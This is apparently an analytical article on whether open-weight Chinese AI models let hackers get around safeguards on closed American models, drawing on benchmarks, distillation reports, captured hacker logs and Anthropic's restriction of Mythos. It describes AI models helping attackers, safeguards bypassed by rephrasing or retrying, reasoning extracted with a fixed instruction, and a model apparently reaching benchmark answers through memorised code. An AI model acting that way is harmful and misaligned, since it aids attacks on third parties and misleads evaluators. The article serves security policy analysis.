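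ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for progress such as crashing the program. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

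Each measure gives a different value of *r*:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 0.60 |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.42 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

An attacker generally wants the outcomes in the last two rows. A thief gains little from crashing a victim's browser or getting only halfway to the files. The average scores therefore exaggerate how well Kimi K3 could replace a leading closed model for a serious attack.

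The last two values are the least certain. No successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes still concluded from the single complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

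### Why a small average gap can hide a large one

CAISI's scoring method helps to explain these differences. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is

**p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)**

On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a model that scores 400 points lower has one tenth of the odds of solving any given task. If an open model trails a closed one by 400 points and the closed model solves a task 99% of the time, the open one solves it 91% of the time, so *r* is 0.92. With the same gap, if the closed model solves a task half the time, the open one solves it 9% of the time, and *r* is 0.18.

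Long attacks widen the difference further, because the risk of failure adds up over many steps. If any mistake ends a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds 52% of the time. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds only 3% of the time, which makes *r* about 0.07. This example overstates the effect, because real models can often recover from a mistake.

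If a safeguard stops 80% of hacking attempts and everyone it stops switches to an open model, harm falls by 4% for easy jobs (*r* = 0.95) and by 68% for hard ones (*r* = 0.15).

*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. That is a good reason to test open models directly and prepare for their misuse. But the gap still determines how much harm a safeguard on the better model prevents.

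### GLM-5.3 closes part of the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the new model on hacking tasks in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Zhipu's own results for the model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result and close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

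Anthropic's researchers largely confirmed the improvement. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had been in April. Epoch AI also got it to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

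In July, Kimi K3 had failed to produce any comparable attack on Chrome's software. The tests differ, but *r* for this kind of work seems to have risen from near zero to a substantial level within weeks. Any estimate of *r* for a hard task can go out of date that quickly.

GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which was eight months older. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

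Irregular also found that some high scores may overstate a model's ability. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models, but both may do worse on a company's private software.

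### Refusals and the closed models in these tests

CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public can't use those versions, so for an abuser who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the open model may be the most capable one available. The versions without safeguards are still the right comparison for *r*, because *r* is based on the assumption that the closed model would have helped.

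GLM-5.2 does have some refusals of its own. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. (It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.)

SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks therefore doesn't contradict CAISI's. The model's refusals seem to depend more on the user's stated intention than on the task, so an abuser can leave the intention out. Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks so consistently that the nonprofit couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web.

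The safeguards on other open models were also easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. Z.ai's extra two weeks of work on GLM-5.3 don't seem to have achieved much, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. All these tests left the models' refusals in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them.

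### Weaker but cheaper

Open models can make up for some of their weakness by costing less. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Cost per task, closed model | Cost per task, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

A full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on other machines may cost more or less.

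If Kimi K3's true success rate on the network attack is one in ten, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But extra attempts wouldn't help a model that can't do a necessary step, and against a real company, each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Models also do better with longer attempts. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to ten million increased the length of hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5 hours. For an attacker with a fixed budget, *r* may therefore be higher than a comparison at equal effort suggests.

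### Copying through distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If Chinese developers also do it with American models, safeguards against mass copying could widen the capability gap and lower *r* for every kind of misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of copying Claude without permission since February. It gives totals for five:

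| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals don't give a fair ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

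Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It says companies got access through networks of fake accounts, some opened with stolen payment cards. They mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working a model writes out before it answers, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning, but Alibaba used a fixed instruction that made Claude write it out again. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

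Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they had come from Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training.

### How much copying explains

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much their models improved as a result. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

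The number of exchanges is a poor predictor of which company builds the best model. Alibaba had about 44 times as many as Z.ai, yet Z.ai made the strongest open-weight hacking model. But Anthropic may have missed some of Z.ai's activity, and it says Z.ai also copied a model from another American company.

Z.ai explains its progress differently. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to artificial practice environments. This doesn't rule out help from Claude, because Anthropic found that Z.ai had used Claude to write training tasks and grade answers, which is part of such training.

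A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If Lebovic is right, open models that rely on distillation don't have to stay a few months behind the closed ones.

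### Whether safeguards against copying widen the gap

Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, blocks requests that look like mass copying, and requires identification from suspicious accounts. It also limits the hacking tasks its publicly available Fable model will do. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse.

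Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, citing what they judged to be weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model to solve hacking challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Fable's safeguards protected it from copying, but GLM-5.3 still ended up with much stronger hacking skills. As with blocking a single piracy site, the effect was limited because a good alternative remained available. Safeguards against copying would probably widen the gap more if every leading American company had them.

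Even a short delay could matter. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an open model four months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about 61% as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 43% as long. Nobody has measured how many months, if any, the safeguards against copying have added to the delay.

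## Hackers who used safeguarded models although open ones existed

Hackers have been able to download capable open-weight models since early 2025, yet many of those researchers caught were using closed American ones. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic confidently identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, and got into a few of them. The group had to get around Anthropic's block on Chinese users, although it could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. Cisco researchers later studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally left online and found that these hackers also used mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

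Hackers may have used safeguarded models because the open ones were poor substitutes (a low *r*), which would make safeguards on closed models worth strengthening. Or the safeguards may have stopped so few requests (a low *b*) that hackers didn't need a substitute. In that case, the safeguards were preventing little harm, with or without Chinese competition.

### One hacker and at least 14 companies

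The most detailed case comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. A hacker had broken into a server and was launching further attacks from it. The server's owner copied the hacker's files and gave them to OALABS, a security research group. The files contained full records of more than 1,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code but also with OpenAI's Codex agent, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

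Uren (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the hacker was a young man in Addis Ababa. OALABS could identify him because he had edited his CV on the hacked server. His instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied most of the technical knowledge he lacked.

The safeguards did little to stop him. In all those sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, or roughly one flag per hundred sessions. Uren says that the hacker eventually got what he wanted every time, so *b* was close to zero for him. Even a *b* of 1% could reduce harm by at most 1%, however bad the alternatives were. OALABS, however, ran into several Claude refusals while building a tool to analyse his logs.

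The hacker also used someone else's Claude, so an identity check on new customers would not have stopped him. A software developer had been running Claude on a rented server for ordinary web projects. The hacker broke into that server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it, including Claude, two weeks later.

Uren, who writes about cybersecurity policy, doesn't think the case proves that safeguards are ineffective. Professional security testers ask for nearly the same work as criminals, so a model can't distinguish them without information about who is asking and why. But he doubts that forcing American companies to adopt far stricter safeguards would achieve much, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

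Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer, and an editor at OALABS suggests Kimi. Both are untested predictions. Uren writes in the same article that open-weight models help experts but can't yet run completely automated campaigns. The hacker's attacks were only partly automated, so both of Uren's claims may be true. But the hacker was not an expert, and a model that speeds up an expert's work might not have been enough for him.

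His case also cannot show whether hackers switch to another model when blocked, because the safeguards never stopped him long enough to make him look for one.

### What hackers did when a model refused

His experience seems to have been typical. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the research behind the Axios article, examined logs from hackers' own computers. Most of the hackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, and this was true of every model and platform the researchers saw.

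Some models did refuse. In one case from the logs, a Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The hacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help, then switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work quickly. The hacker's AI agent then copied a database of records on more than 1,300 users. For this person, *s* was 1 and *r* was high enough for the attack to succeed.

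Two other hackers kept using safeguarded models. One, who knew little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model write software to overwhelm websites with traffic. The model began to object only after it had delivered a working version, and the hacker kept arguing with it. The other, a Portuguese-speaking operator who may have been doing some legitimate testing, had several requests refused. For example, the model wouldn't run one attack on a live website without written authorisation. It still helped with password attacks in other conversations.

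Both were still getting much of what they wanted, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have done after a firm refusal. A model that refuses inconsistently may even keep people from switching, because trying again takes less effort than setting up another model.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it isn't representative of everyone Anthropic banned.

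Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much Claude had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found more people using Claude inside networks those people had already broken into, rather than just to prepare for an attack.

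Preparation was still far more common. Of the 832 users, 560 had Claude help them develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. A model a few months behind the best can probably write ordinary malware, so by early 2026 many of these users could have used an open model without losing much. They may have preferred Claude because it was convenient. Four fifths of them misused Claude Code, which comes ready to write and run programs. Someone who downloads a model's weights has to find suitable hardware and connect the model to an agent.

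Anthropic's September 2026 report describes its most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking spy, whom Anthropic links to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them.

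The activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude at the customer's expense. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets hackers use Claude for free, and Claude's records attribute their activity to the key's owner.

Other criminals sell such access. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that most "criminal AI" on sale is a mainstream model with its safeguards bypassed, resold access to a legitimate service, or a scam in which the seller takes the money and disappears. Models built from scratch for crime are very rare. Anthropic also found a group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude credentials for resale.

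For many hackers, the closest alternative to a banned Claude account is therefore another Claude account, so *r* equals 1. Hackers would get around bans this way even if no Chinese company had released an open-weight model. But unlike someone running a downloaded model, a hacker with a stolen key still faces Claude's refusals, and Anthropic can cancel the key once someone notices the theft.

### No cyber misuse found on Fable and Mythos

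All the cyber cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have additional safeguards. It says these safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. If they are the reason no such activity was found, *b* can be high even for skilled attackers.

Other explanations are possible. Mythos was open only to selected users, so most hackers never had a chance to misuse it. Mythos Preview also dates only from April 2026, so hackers had about five of the report's nine months to get hold of it. And Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Someone skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards might also know how to avoid detection.

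Hackers also had little reason to struggle with Fable while Opus would do what they wanted. People blocked by the safeguards on one product can switch to a less restricted product from the same company, as happened with Grok on X and Grok's own app. Z.ai had likewise turned to Opus when Fable's safeguards obstructed its copying.

At least one group wanted something better than the models on general sale. This Russian-speaking group, which had previously stolen data from hotel-booking companies, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The group was evidently not satisfied with the open models it could have downloaded for free. Its failure is some evidence for restricting access, but not evidence about whether refusals work, because the group never reached the model.

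The absence of known misuse of Fable could mean that its safeguards work or that hackers stayed with Opus. A better test will come when Anthropic withdraws the older Opus models or gives them the same protections. If hackers then fail on Fable too, or leave for open models, that would be much stronger evidence that Fable's safeguards stop them.

### Whether monitoring deterred hackers

Refusals may not have been the main obstacle for attackers. In June 2026, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could often get past refusals and obtain new accounts, but couldn't stop the AI provider from logging what they did. If they were discovered later, he writes, they risked exposing their methods, goals and targets. He thinks this risk was serious enough to limit attackers' use of AI agents.

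His argument can be put as a simple comparison. Let *C* be what a closed model is worth to an attacker, *O* what the best open model is worth, *p* the chance that the logs expose the attacker and *L* the resulting loss. The attacker prefers the closed model when

**C − p × L > O**

Suppose, as an invented example, that *C* is 100 and *p* is 20%. A petty criminal who would lose 50 if exposed values the closed model at 90 and will use it until an open model is worth more than that. A spy agency that would lose 600 values the closed model at −20, so it will use no AI until an open model is worth something to it. As open models improve, they should therefore attract cautious attackers before careless ones.

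Deterrence of this kind doesn't show up in *b*, because a deterred attacker never makes an attempt. If Saxe is right, closed models' safeguards prevented more harm than the refusal counts suggest.

Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 ended this deterrence. It was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long, largely independent tasks. A group can run it privately on eight high-end Nvidia chips. Saxe predicts a black market in access to such models, like those for malware and stolen passwords, so attackers wouldn't need their own chips.

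Anthropic's report shows that hackers who use its models risk being identified from the logs. The company worked out that two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying computing at a university in Hunan, and that one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The dark-web forums ban members for using commercial AI services, for fear of identification, which suggests that monitoring deters some people.

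But plenty of hackers accepted the risk. The Russian spy had a lot to lose from exposure but still used Claude at almost every stage of the operation. Stolen keys reduce *p* because the account points to the wrong person, though the company can still see the targets and methods. Some hackers don't seem to have thought about exposure at all, such as the one who edited his CV on a server he had broken into.

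### Attacks with open-weight models since June 2026

Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, Axios reported. Several investigations have since identified the models used in real attacks. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) summarises one by the security company Hunt.io. Callahan's *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails* (2026) describes another by Unit 42, a security research group. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* covers the work of TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports the findings of CrowdStrike, an American security company, which published another investigation itself in *VAPOR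 PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

| Investigator | Period in 2026 | Attackers | Models they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt.io | Discovered in June | Chinese hackers targeting governments and financial companies | Claude and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Unit 42 | Reported by early August | A Chinese-speaking group | DeepSeek, after trying Claude, Codex and others |
| TeamT5 | Reported in summer | Groups affiliated with the Chinese state | Mostly DeepSeek, sometimes Claude |
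| CrowdStrike | May–August | Four groups, working in Chinese, Spanish and English, Indonesian, and Russian | Largely Claude, also DeepSeek |
| CrowdStrike | October | Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | DeepSeek and another commercial model |

Unit 42's case is the clearest example of safeguards driving attackers to a different model. According to Callahan, the attackers tested Claude, Codex and half a dozen other tools, then chose DeepSeek because it had the fewest restrictions.

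TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, says that Chinese hackers value Western models but find them much harder to misuse, and favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails". This suggests that closed models' safeguards do hinder attackers, contrary to the impression the Addis Ababa case gives. It also suggests that *r* was below 1 for these groups but high enough to be useful. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other causes may have contributed.

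TeamT5 had seen no attacks that used Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and believes it is too expensive for hackers to run. The most capable open-weight model may therefore be a worse guide to *r* than a weaker one that hackers can afford.

By October, attackers were using DeepSeek in very large campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations. A single server running ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI hacking agents, directed attacks at organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. The campaign was larger than the one using Claude that Anthropic had discovered 13 months earlier, but the attackers also used a second commercial model, so its scale may not be due to DeepSeek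 alone.

These cases support Saxe's warning that serious attackers would use open-weight models, but not his account of the turning point. The investigators identified DeepSeek, not GLM-5.2, and Hunt.io's attackers had V4-Pro running alongside Claude at about the time GLM-5.2 came out. Hackers also kept using Claude through the summer. (Investigations take months, so attacks that used GLM-5.2 may still come to light.)

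It is also unclear how many of these attackers ran DeepSeek privately. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models, and CrowdStrike's reference to "another commercial LLM" suggests Vapor Panda may have used the paid service. In that case, DeepSeek could have logged the group's activity. A group that works for the Chinese state may worry less about a Chinese company's logs than about Anthropic's.

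Axios mentions that the security company Dream found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, because an agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

### Who is missing from the evidence

A company can see misuse only on its own service. Suppose that 1,000 hackers use a closed model and the developer catches 300. The next year, stricter safeguards drive away 500 of the 1,000, but better detection lets the developer catch 300 of those who remain. It would report 300 cases again whether the hackers who left had moved to DeepSeek or had stopped using AI for hacking. Neither Anthropic's 832 bans nor its September cases can distinguish between these possibilities.

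Evidence from outside the AI companies also has gaps. Cisco Talos relied on logs that programs such as Claude Code and Codex leave on a user's computer, so its sample overrepresents hackers who used commercial services. CrowdStrike and Hunt.io saw attackers using both open and closed models, but only because the attackers had left their servers exposed. Cautious attackers, who have the most reason to run a model privately, are the least likely to make that mistake. Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and even TeamT5 couldn't always tell.

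The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because a hacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no attack to investigate, while one who switches models and succeeds may end up in a report. The Spanish-speaking hacker and the group Unit 42 reported on both switched, but researchers might have found the same two cases even if a hundred others had given up.

For hackers as a whole, the evidence shows only that *s* is above zero. For state-backed groups it is probably close to 1, since TeamT5 found several of them already using DeepSeek throughout their operations. For unskilled hackers it could be almost anything. Setting up an open model takes effort and money, which should keep *s* down, but ready-made alternatives are plentiful. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the hosting site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and people had downloaded them more than 22 million times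 in 30 days (Alger, 2026). Most of those downloads presumably had nothing to do with hacking, and one person may have made many of them.

Researchers could get a better estimate by following hackers after a ban. Anthropic already publishes technical traces of some attackers it bans, including their servers' internet addresses. Security companies could look for later attacks from the same servers and try to identify which model the hackers used. They would miss anyone who changed servers, but they could observe some of the hackers a safeguard had stopped.

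## Restricting the strongest hacking models, and what it did for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so the restriction could only delay attackers. How much the delay helps depends on how much defenders repair in that time and how much defensive work the restrictions prevent.

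### Who could use Mythos and Fable, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Mythos had already found flaws that people had missed for years. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison supports holding the model back and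 describes the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to ordinary users. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) gives the day as the Tuesday before the order. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against hacking. A sister model, Mythos 5, went only to selected organisations.

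Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut both models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government didn't publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Anthropic says the government issued it because officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

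The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to selected American organisations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to arrange access for its other Glasswing partners. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

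| From | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone, with safeguards against hacking |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone again |
| 1 July | Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, with safeguards that users can remove |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals whom Anthropic has verified |

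The June order cut off attackers and defenders alike for 19 days, with little apparent benefit. Anthropic later reported no malicious hacking on Fable, so there is no sign that attackers had used the Amazon researchers' method in the three days before the order. Midway through the shutdown, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which anyone, including foreigners, could download, although it was much worse than Mythos at building attacks.

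In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on browser flaws. Defenders in Glasswing therefore had four to five months before anyone could download a comparable model. Some had slightly longer because they had used Mythos for several weeks before the launch. GLM-5.3 still trailed at long attacks on networks, so the delay was longer for those attacks.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

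Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. After about a month, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Companies that own their code could act on such findings quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. These examples come from Anthropic, which presumably chose them because they went well. Companies outside Glasswing could also make progress with weaker models. Customers of a new Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was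 generally available.

Much open-source software, by contrast, depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic sends many of the flaws its models find to one of six security firms, which reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The project's maintainers must then write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users must install it. By late May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

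The table compares Anthropic's public counts from May and November. A post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list preserves the May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
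| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Recent reports don't fully explain the low share of patches. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later, well beyond the 90 days that researchers conventionally wait before publishing a flaw. Anthropic's update gives a much more encouraging average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but this probably covers only flaws already patched. On 22 May, those were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported.

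Some of these figures overstate the problem. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic misses some of those patches. Nearly two thirds of its reports also went to maintainers without an outside check, so a few may be false alarms. But the backlog leaves out flaws that maintainers haven't heard about. By November, the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,862 of the findings it sent through those firms. Some of the rest were already known or were of a kind that maintainers don't intend to fix. Another 31,590 candidates hadn't gone through outside review.

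Large companies therefore used the head start much better than open-source projects did. Giving Mythos to more people in April wouldn't have helped the open-source projects much, since Anthropic alone was finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. It would have helped companies outside the programme that can repair their own products. Commey's model predicts this kind of drawback when a restriction holds back defenders as well as attackers.

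Anyone who is slow to install patches also loses the head start abruptly, because attackers can see from a patch where the flaw was. Epoch AI's Firefox test with GLM-5.3 suggests that they can now use that information cheaply.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP would later treat as valid. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both flaws were in parts of PHP that nearly every request uses. This made them dangerous and hard to fix without breaking other software.

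The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, traces the memory flaw to 2024. One of these developers noticed the first signs of it while fixing another problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The small security team decided by consensus, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

The team lacked proof that the flaw was dangerous. The foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026, but that evidently didn't raise the alarm. The proof came through OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme launched on 22 June with the security company Trail of Bits. It combines OpenAI's best hacking models with engineers who check the findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced 64 proposed code changes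 and 51 other bug reports across 19 projects. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) notes that the programme gave open-source projects access to models that OpenAI otherwise restricts.

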